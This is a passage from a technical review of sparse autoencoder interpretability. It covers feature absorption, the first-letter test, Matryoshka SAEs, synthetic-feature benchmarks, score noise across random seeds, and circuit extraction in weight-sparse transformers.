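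Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty also rewards every step towards this solution. Let $f_g$ and $f_s$ be the directions of the general and the specific feature, at right angles and of length 1, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent responds to $f_g - \delta f_s$ and adds $f_g$ to the output. The specific latent responds to $f_s$ and adds $f_s + \delta f_g$. When both features are present, the latents have activations $1-\delta$ and 1, and the output is

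$$(1-\delta)f_g + (f_s + \delta f_g) = f_g + f_s$$

which is exact for any $\delta$. The average sum of activations, which the penalty acts on, is

$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (2-\delta) = 0.06 - 0.01\,\delta$$

so gradient descent can slide all the way to $\delta = 1$. (The proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than 1. If training fixes its length, the latent has to fire at √2 instead, and the sum falls to about 0.054 rather than 0.05, which is still an improvement.) TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their K places for another latent, and Chanin and colleagues found it in a variant of these too.

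They also tested the argument on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one), absorption appeared. Varying the strength of the general feature made the absorption partial, so the general feature's latent still fired when the specific feature was present, but at 0.22 instead of 1. Absorption was also partial when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

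These four features were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, so there was no superposition. The absorption came from the hierarchy among the features and the pressure for sparsity. A standard SAE would therefore still have absorption even if a regularizer removed all superposition, which makes the absorption rate an odd choice of evidence that a model has become easier to decompose.

### The first-letter test

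To measure absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues use prompts that give a few words with their first letters and then ask for the first letter of another word. The test has five steps:

1. For each letter, train a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the model's activations at the word in question. The probe supplies a direction for "starts with S" and shows on which words the model represents it.
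2. Use k-sparse probing to find the SAE's main latents for that letter, including any splits.
3. On words held back from training, collect those that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
4. For each such word, estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would lower the score (logit) that the model gives the correct letter, relative to the average for the other letters.
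5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe's direction (cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The word "short" is an example of absorption. In a layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59, one latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing this latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing it had no significant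 effect, so the latent must have affected spelling through that direction.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more in wider and sparser ones. Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption increased in six of their seven SAE designs as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Bussmann and colleagues report a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, which means the main latents missed about half of the words in a way that met the test's criteria.

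The test is deliberately conservative and does not count cases where a main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so changing the activations at the word has little effect.

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test to cover these cases. Instead of removing latents, they measure how much each one contributes along the probe's direction. If the main latents together contribute $M$ and the absorbing latents contribute $A$, the score for a word is

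$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

When the main latents supply 3 units and others supply 1, the score is 0.25. A word scores 0 if the main latents account for the whole direction, and the final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. This metric works at any layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction. The published settings also count every other latent with a positive contribution, however small. An SAE that spreads letter information thinly over hundreds of latents would therefore score badly even if no single latent had replaced the main ones.

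Neither version of the absorption rate penalizes a latent for firing too often, so a latent that fires on nearly everything has no absorption because it misses nothing. In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. A low absorption rate is therefore a good sign only if precision is also reasonable.

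### Matryoshka SAEs and hedging

A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested dictionaries. In the version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (A further term, which keeps latents from going permanently inactive, is left out here.) If "female words" is in the smallest dictionary and "Lily" is only in a larger one, a hole at "Lily" would increase the smallest dictionary's error, so the general latent keeps firing there.

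At an L0 of 40, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and the average number of latents per letter from three to one. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. Spliced loss was similar to that of other designs, especially at higher L0. The model was the same throughout, so absorption can fall tenfold without the model becoming any easier to decompose.

Matryoshka SAEs have another cost, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe. Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, and a latent for one feature mixes in part of another that is correlated with it. Suppose a general feature is present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on a fifth of those, and the SAE has room for only one latent. If the latent represents the general feature alone, the squared error is 1 on 5% of inputs,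 or 0.05 on average. Adding 0.2 of the specific feature's direction gives

$$0.20 \times 0.2^2 + 0.05 \times 0.8^2 = 0.04$$

The reconstruction is better, but the latent is less pure. An SAE trained on such data showed both effects. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help because the latent fires no more often than before.

As dictionaries grow, absorption gets worse but hedging lessens. To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training, and measure how far the old latents' directions move along the new ones, compared with random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't reach zero even with 65,536. One new latent, for style sheets in web pages, drew most heavily on an old latent for the "rel" attribute used to link to them.

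The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they hedge more. Giving them less weight in the loss lets hedging and absorption partly cancel. SAEs that weighted each level at about 0.75 of the next larger one did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, and still had little absorption. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another L0.

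### When L0 is wrong

An SAE can also mix features because its L0 is too low, even if it has enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, its latents mixed correlated features, and its squared reconstruction error was 2.73. A dictionary made of the true features had a higher error, 4.88, at the same L0, so a sparsity–reconstruction frontier would rank the SAE's mixed dictionary above the true one.

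An L0 that is too low causes mixing in all latents. An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but many latents stay correct. Raising L0 later in training didn't fully repair the damage from starting too low.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average similarity between the directions $d_i$ of an SAE's $h$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

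If latents share parts of the same features, their directions overlap and this number rises. On the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. For the paper's SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Single concepts were also easiest to detect from a few latents at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The number can be nearly constant over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out values that are far too low than for finding the best one.

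There may be no single best L0. Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, and that the best L0 varied by letter.

### SAEs trained on the latents of other SAEs

A latent can also combine concepts that merely tend to occur together, like the "red square" latent described earlier. To look for such combinations, we can train a second, much smaller SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents. In one well-known example, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "German" and "starts with E", the second of which absorption would lead us to expect.

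Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained the two SAEs together and penalized the main SAE for having directions that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the correlation between latents by 7.5% and raised the average fuzzing score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One latent for the word "too" was replaced by separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". However, squared error increased by 9.3%, and splicing in the SAE raised the model's loss by 3.1%, up from 2.5%.

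The improvement was uneven, since only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty made the correlations worse, possibly because some latents should share a direction. If a meta-SAE decomposes a regularized model's latents less well, the latents may be purer, or the model may have lost some of the structure that related concepts shared.

### What a lower rate says about a regularized model

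If a regularized model has a lower absorption rate than its baseline with the same kind of SAE, the improvement could be real. For example, the model might now represent "starts with S" and "short" with strengths that vary more independently, so a single latent can't stand in for both and the general latent becomes more reliable. Even then, the artificial data suggest that absorption would become partial before it disappeared. The original test doesn't count partial absorption, so it would exaggerate the improvement.

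A different suitable L0 could produce the same result. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, report scores from which we can calculate absorption rates for Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. Without changing the language models, they also trained SAEs on text in which "..." replaced 30% of the tokens, to break up words that usually occur together.

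| L0 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B, masked text | Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M, masked text |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 9.2% | 5.4% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| 40 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| 80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 160 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

In Gemma, doubling L0 from 20 to 40 cut the absorption rate by more than two thirds. If a regularizer halves the number of features active on a typical token, an L0 of 20 may fit the new model about as well as 40 fit the old one, and the rate at 20 could fall by a similar amount. The new model would be sparser, which may be useful, but its general latents would be no more reliable than the baseline's are at a suitable L0.

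The comparison between Gemma and Pythia is also hard to interpret because a dictionary of 4,096 latents has 5.3 times as many latents as Pythia has dimensions, but only 1.8 times as many as Gemma has. Karvonen and colleagues add that small models like Pythia-160M probably represent spelling less well, and they found substantially different patterns for Pythia-160M in all their scores based on labelled concepts.

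A model that represents letters more weakly can have a lower absorption rate for that reason alone, because the test leaves out words that the probe gets wrong. A regularizer that penalizes active latents can train the model to stop representing "starts with S" on the word "short", just as it can train the SAE to stop activating the general "starts with S" latent on that word. If the probe classifies 1,000 words correctly in the baseline model and 200 of them are absorbed, the rate is 20%. If the regularized model then stops representing the first letter of 150 of those 200 words, the probe gets them wrong and they drop out of the test. The rate falls to 50 out of 850, or about 6%, even though the general latents still don't activate on any of the 200 words.

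Researchers can check for this by testing both models on the same list of words and reporting how often each model names the right letter, how often the probe finds it, and how often the main latents fire. In the example, the probe's total drops from 1,000 to 850 while the latents' misses stay at 200. If the model still spells as well as before but the probe does worse, the letter may be stored in a form that a linear probe can't read. The main latents also need to meet a minimum F1 score. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4, which excludes many latents that avoid misses by firing on almost everything.

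To rule out a difference in suitable L0 as the explanation, researchers can compare the models' whole curves across L0 at several widths, along with the points where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to rise. A real gain should appear when each model is measured at its own suitable L0. Researchers should also report hedging, because the absorption rate can fall when latents start to mix features instead of failing to fire on some examples of a feature.

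The original test's cutoff of 1 is measured in the model's logits. If a regularizer halves all the logits, an effect of 1.5 becomes 0.75 and no longer counts. Clear cases like "short", with an effect above 6, would still pass, and Chanin and colleagues say that any cutoff from 0.5 to 3 works about equally well, but scaling the cutoff to each model is safer. A regularizer that makes attention copy the letter at an earlier layer would also reduce the effects, so the layer under test has to come before the copying happens in both models.

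Several SAEs per model are also necessary. In the table, masking lowered Gemma's rate at an L0 of 40 but raised it from 1.0% to 2.7% at 80, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether that is noise. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks excluded absorption scores on the grounds that they diagnose one specific failure and don't measure general quality, so it doesn't show how noisy they are.

First letters are only one kind of hierarchy, and a regularizer that affects spelling might not affect other kinds, such as countries within continents or animals within larger groups. A general claim needs tests on those too. Researchers can also repeat the comparison with Matryoshka SAEs. If the difference between the models disappears, a better dictionary on the baseline would have given the same benefit without retraining the model.

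## Tests with known true features and with repeated runs

First letters are easy to label, but they are a tiny part of what a language model represents. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to check a whole dictionary against. Researchers can get around this by making artificial activations from features they choose themselves. They can also repeat a measurement, or the training behind it, to see how much a score varies when nothing of interest has changed.

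### Measuring the recovery of known features

To make synthetic activations, researchers choose a set of directions $d_i$, usually at random. For each sample, they decide at random which features are active and how strongly, then add up the directions:

$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, or zero if the feature is inactive. An SAE trains on millions of these sums without being given the directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) then compares the SAE's latents with the true features in two ways.

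Matched direction similarity, which most papers call the mean correlation coefficient, compares directions. It pairs each latent's direction $w_j$ with a different true feature, choosing the pairs so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and averages over the $n$ pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

All the vectors have length 1, so a perfect match contributes 1. Three latents with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 would score 0.75.

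The F1 of firing measures how accurately each latent detects when its best-matching feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 samples and its latent fires on 120, including 80 of those 100. Precision is 80/120, recall is 80/100, and F1 is 0.73. The final score is the average F1 over all latents.

The two measures can disagree. A latent with the right direction but too low a threshold has a high similarity and a poor F1, because it fires too often. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths more variable, similarity rose and F1 fell for every SAE design. If a dictionary is smaller than the list of true features, neither measure penalizes it for the features it leaves out, so some researchers also calculate the share of true features that have a close match.

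### Good reconstruction with most features missing

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. In the more realistic version, the feature frequencies had a long tail, ranging from about 6% of samples for the most common features to about three in a million for the rarest.

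All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not distinguish them. But the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, and almost all of those features were common ones.

The long tail explains part of this. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity and the most common 43% for almost 99%, so an SAE can miss the rare ones and still reconstruct most of the activity. But the TopK SAE explained no more of the variance than the other three, even though the features it recovered cover far more of the activity. The other three presumably reconstructed much of the remaining activity with directions that weren't true features.

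A second version, in which all features were equally common, supports this. The same three designs explained about 67% of the variance, and the BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200 features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit on the average.

They also argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, since their features are active independently of each other. That isn't obvious, because using so few dimensions makes their test harder in another way. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. With the same ratio of features to dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.09. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs fairly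 well while recovering very few features, but 7% to 9% is not an estimate of what SAEs recover from language models.

*SynthSAEBench* is meant to be more realistic. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" would under "animal". Others are merely correlated. About 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than there are features to cover.

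Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on both measures, despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly.

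The experiments that varied the data are more relevant to comparing two models, because a regularizer also changes the data that the SAE receives. Reducing the number of dimensions made the features overlap more, and most SAE designs then explained less variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less accurately. A regularizer that reduced superposition could therefore make these SAEs reconstruct the data less well even though the features had become easier to find. Strengthening the correlations between features caused the opposite error, raising explained variance while slightly lowering F1. This fits the earlier concern about regularizers that make features occur together more often.

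### SAEBench and its eight scores

Reconstruction is only one of the scores that researchers report. The most widely used collection is SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues built to compare SAE designs and tried out on more than 200 SAEs. It has eight scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's output |
| Automated interpretability | How well descriptions of latents predict where they are active |
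| k-sparse probing | How well k latents identify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | How often other latents stand in for a concept's main latents |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject and leaves others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
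| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

To compute a k-sparse probing score for a concept such as "this text is in French", the tester records how active each latent is on French texts and on others, then trains a simple classifier on the k latents whose average activity differs most. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. SAEBench uses k = 1, 2 and 5. A high score at k = 1 means that one latent is nearly enough to detect the concept.

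Karvonen and colleagues also trained classifiers on k coordinates of the activations, without an SAE. For Gemma-2-2B these classifiers scored 0.65, and all the SAEs did clearly better. Comparing two models requires this baseline for both, because a regularizer that concentrates concepts in single neurons would raise the baseline as well as the SAE score. The improvement would then come from the model's neurons, and the SAE might have contributed nothing to it.

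They warn that probing gave SAEs of very different designs and sizes similar scores, and that some scores based on labelled concepts were noisy. They also don't combine the eight scores into one, because people who use SAEs for different purposes would weight them differently. Developers of a regularizer therefore have some freedom to choose which scores to emphasize, and more if some of the scores are unreliable.

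### Checking the scores against the truth

In May 2026 Chanin published an audit of six scores: k-sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and sae-probes, a newer version of probing that uses 113 classification tasks where the original uses five datasets. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text, so Chanin could check only probing, SCR and TPP against known features.

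The check used the 16,384-feature dataset from *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven values of L0, and added an oracle, which is an artificial SAE with 4,096 of the true directions and exactly the right activations. The oracle scores 1 on both truth measures by construction.

Chanin then built synthetic versions of the tasks. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. The combinations imitate human concepts that cover several of a model's features. For example, "the letter L" may cover one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter. An SAE with 4,096 latents should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, so if the score is a good measure, better SAEs should score higher on tasks about those features. Tasks about the 12,288 rarer features were a negative control, on which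 the score should not correlate with SAE quality.

The table gives rank correlations between each score and matched direction similarity, the truth measure, across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the score puts the SAEs in the same order as the truth measure, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The three columns are for k = 1, 4 and 16 in probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 deleted latents in TPP and SCR.

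| Score | Features in the task | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probing | Single, common | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing | Combined, common | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Probing | Single, rare | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Probing | Combined, rare | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| TPP | Common | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP | Rare | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | Common | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

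Probing did reasonably well, but it followed the F1 of firing less closely, probably because the classifier can set its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often doesn't lower its accuracy. Probing accuracy also saturated. With 16 latents, it was above 0.99 on single common features for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' direction similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

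TPP had almost no relationship with quality at its standard setting of ten deleted latents. It tracked quality better on the rare features, even though it should not track quality there.

At SCR's standard setting, also ten latents, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though SCR looks acceptable if the oracle is left out. When 50 or more latents were deleted, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. A plausible reason is that a good dictionary keeps the misleading cue in one or two latents, so deleting ten or 500 also removes many that are unrelated to the cue and that the classifier may need.

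SCR and TPP also failed a simpler test on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin scored four SAEs at intervals during training. When 500 latents were deleted, both scores fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. At the standard setting, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

Chanin repeated the synthetic tests on three altered datasets, with five newly trained SAEs for each. When the strengths of the features varied more, SCR's correlation with direction similarity was 0.90. When every feature was active 1.5 times as often, the correlation was −0.10. Five SAEs give only a rough estimate, but many regularizers change how often features are active, so a score could track quality well on the baseline model and fail to do so on the regularized model.

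In another control, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Each latent fired as before but contributed another latent's direction to the output, so the reconstruction was nonsense. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.790 and sae-probes at 0.881, while RAVEL dropped from 0.697 to 0.290 and both SCR and TPP fell to about zero. So SCR and TPP do detect gross damage, whereas automated interpretability and probing can't detect damage confined to the decoder. Replacing the whole SAE with a random one of equal L0 lowered every score, but automated interpretability was still 0.694.

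### How much a score moves when nothing has changed

Chanin also scored one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed. The seed affects which latents and texts the test picks and how its classifiers train. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across runs.

We can turn this into a minimum reliable difference, the smallest gap between two single scores that noise alone would rarely produce. If each score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. For a 95% test with $s$ estimated from only five runs, the multiplier is 2.78, so the threshold is

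$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

This gives a threshold of 0.016 for automated interpretability. The threshold is 0.004 for the best probing score, sae-probes with one latent, 0.035 for the original single-latent probing, and 0.083 for TPP with 50 deleted latents. These figures are only a guide, because the noise differed by up to about a factor of two between the four SAEs that Chanin tested.

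By this standard, some reported gains are too small to count. For example, adapting Gemma-2-2B to a fixed SAE raised the single-latent probing score from 0.732 to 0.760. That gain of 0.028 is below the threshold of 0.035, although the threshold comes from a different SAE.

Suppose a regularizer raises automated interpretability from 0.84 to 0.85. This gain is below the 0.016 threshold, so we can't distinguish it from noise with one score per model. Scoring each SAE five times and comparing the averages would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and the gain would then be large enough to show that one particular SAE scores higher than another. It still wouldn't show that the regularizer was responsible, because a newly trained SAE or model might have scored differently.

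Sampling latents also adds noise. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation of the interpretability score fell from 0.004 to 0.002. This noise is harder to remove when comparing two models, because they have no latents in common. The experimenter has to sample from each separately, and an unlucky sample can favour either one.

Retraining the SAE adds more variation. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds, and scored them at nine points between 60 million and 300 million tokens of training. As mentioned earlier, only seven of the 34 scores reliably separated the versions: the four reconstruction scores, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and one of RAVEL's three scores. For automated interpretability, differences between the versions accounted for 16% of the variance, the seed for 11%, and changes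 between checkpoints of the same run for 72%. Some of the change between checkpoints may be real improvement during training.

The scores also disagreed with each other, especially on similar SAEs. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for four SAEs of clearly different kinds, but 0.08 for four similar ones. A developer who reports many scores will therefore usually have some that rank the new method higher, even if the method does nothing. Nine of the 34 scores (26%) ranked a different SAE version first for each of the three seeds, compared with the 38% expected if the rankings were random. Anyone who had trained each version only once would have missed this variation and had a winner to report.

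### Different dictionaries from the same activations

The seed also changes which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

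Many of the unshared latents were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. So if someone lists striking latents found in a regularized model but not in its baseline, the regularizer may not be the reason, because a second SAE trained on the baseline might have found them too.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result, a matched direction similarity of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on a language model from two different seeds, with no true features used. This conflicts with the 30% figure less than it seems to. If 60% of latents had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53, the average would be 0.80 even though 40% of the latents had no good match.

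Song and colleagues propose consistency between runs as a standard score for SAEs. On a small synthetic dataset, with 16 features in eight dimensions, the score ended up close to the similarity with the true features. But runs can also agree on a latent that doesn't match a true feature. The pressure for sparsity causes absorption in every run, so two SAEs can learn the same general latent and have it fail to activate on the same inputs where it should.

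In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Deleting stable latents damaged reconstruction and prediction much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. Unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided a shared region into different sets of directions.

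Consistency may also be a useful score for regularized models because it passed a control that automated interpretability scores have failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, while automated interpretability scores could still be high.

Consistency across runs can still rise without any gain in understanding. Paulo and Belrose found more shared latents in smaller models and in smaller SAEs, so a regularizer that makes a model represent less could improve consistency. The SAE's settings also affect consistency. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, raising K from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three runs on Pythia-70M and found about 64% of latents stable at K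 = 64, 56% at K = 128 and 3% at K = 256. As with other scores, using the same K for both models can therefore favour one of them.

Training many SAEs per model takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues also tried to predict from a single run which latents are stable. Their predictor uses six simple statistics, such as how strongly a latent fires and how close it is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it identified the stable one about 87% of the time. When they applied it unchanged to GPT-2, it did worse than guessing (41%), because one of the statistics varied 142 times as much there as in Pythia-70M. Rescaling the statistics for GPT-2 raised its accuracy to 77%. A regularizer that changes the scale of the activations could make a predictor built on the baseline less accurate in the same way.

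All three studies that counted shared latents trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the latents easier to match, so independent runs may differ more than these studies found.

### Variation between trained models

Researchers need several pairs of trained models because the language model also varies with its random seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions became more similar early in training, then diverged. They slowly became more similar again in larger models, but never did in smaller ones. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. Many regularizer experiments use small models, whose predictions change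 most when they are retrained with a new seed.

The effect on interpretability scores is easy to underestimate. Return to the gain from 0.84 to 0.85, and suppose (these numbers are invented) that the score has a standard deviation of 0.004 from scoring, 0.005 from retraining the SAE and 0.008 from retraining the model. If the three sources are independent, the threshold for one regularized model against one baseline is

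$$1.96\sqrt{2\,(0.004^2 + 0.005^2 + 0.008^2)} \approx 0.028$$

The gain is now just over a third of the threshold for one pair of models. Scoring each SAE many times to remove the scoring noise entirely would lower the threshold only to 0.026. Using ten independently trained pairs, each with its own SAEs, would lower it to 0.009, slightly below the gain.

Researchers could measure these standard deviations without training new models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs for each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and data orders. Training was mostly consistent, but a few runs were outliers. Since none of these models has a regularizer, the spread of a score across the ten runs would show how large a gain can arise from starting weights and data order alone. An outlier would also show how much a single unlucky baseline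 run could exaggerate a new method's gain.

### What synthetic features can't settle

Repeated runs can measure variation in real models, but only synthetic data has known true features. In the synthetic datasets, every feature is a single direction by assumption, which may not be true of real models. The days of the week, for instance, may lie on a circle that no single direction captures. An SAE could score perfectly on synthetic data and still divide such a circle into arbitrary pieces.

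Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because an SAE design that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the settings being realistic, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much those features overlap and correlate. Results can vary widely with the settings. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of features with one choice of frequencies and 43% with another. A failure under settings harsher than those of real models would be weak evidence about how SAEs perform in practice.

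Synthetic activations are also not computed by a language model from an input or used by one to make a prediction. They therefore can't show whether a latent plays any part in what a model does, and there is no model to train with regularization.

Researchers can imitate one suspected side effect at a time. They could generate two datasets with the same list of features, make the features in one more correlated, less overlapping or less often active, and compute every score on both. If a score rises by 0.02 while the F1 of firing stays the same or falls, researchers would need to rule out that side effect as the cause of a similar rise in a real regularized model before concluding that the model had become easier to decompose. They could start by measuring the correlations between latents in the regularized and unregularized models.

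## Circuit size in models trained to be sparse

Circuit size is meant to measure a model's computation more directly than SAE scores do. If a regularized model needs fewer units and connections than its baseline to perform a task, an analyst has less to explain for that task. But the comparison depends on searching equally well for the smallest circuit in both models, and researchers differ in what they count toward a circuit's size.

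### Extracting a circuit

A circuit consists of nodes joined by edges. Gao and colleagues defined both as finely as they could in their 2025 study of weight-sparse transformers. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one layer's read from or write to one coordinate (channel) of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit has one neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one, which makes three nodes and two edges.

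To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues freeze the model's weights and give every node a mask, which is either on or off. A node works normally while its mask is on. Turning the mask off fixes the node's activation at its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The same masks apply to every prompt and every token. Training adjusts them to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\,k$$

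where $k$ is the number of nodes left on and $c$ is the price of each one. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so each mask depends on a hidden continuous number, and training uses the slope of a smooth curve in place of the switch's sudden jump.

They then adjust $k$ until the circuit just reaches a target loss on the task, usually 0.15. Every task is a choice between two completions, so guessing would give a loss of 0.69. A circuit would reach a loss of 0.15 if it gave the right completion a probability of about 86% every time. The score is the number of edges between the remaining nodes.

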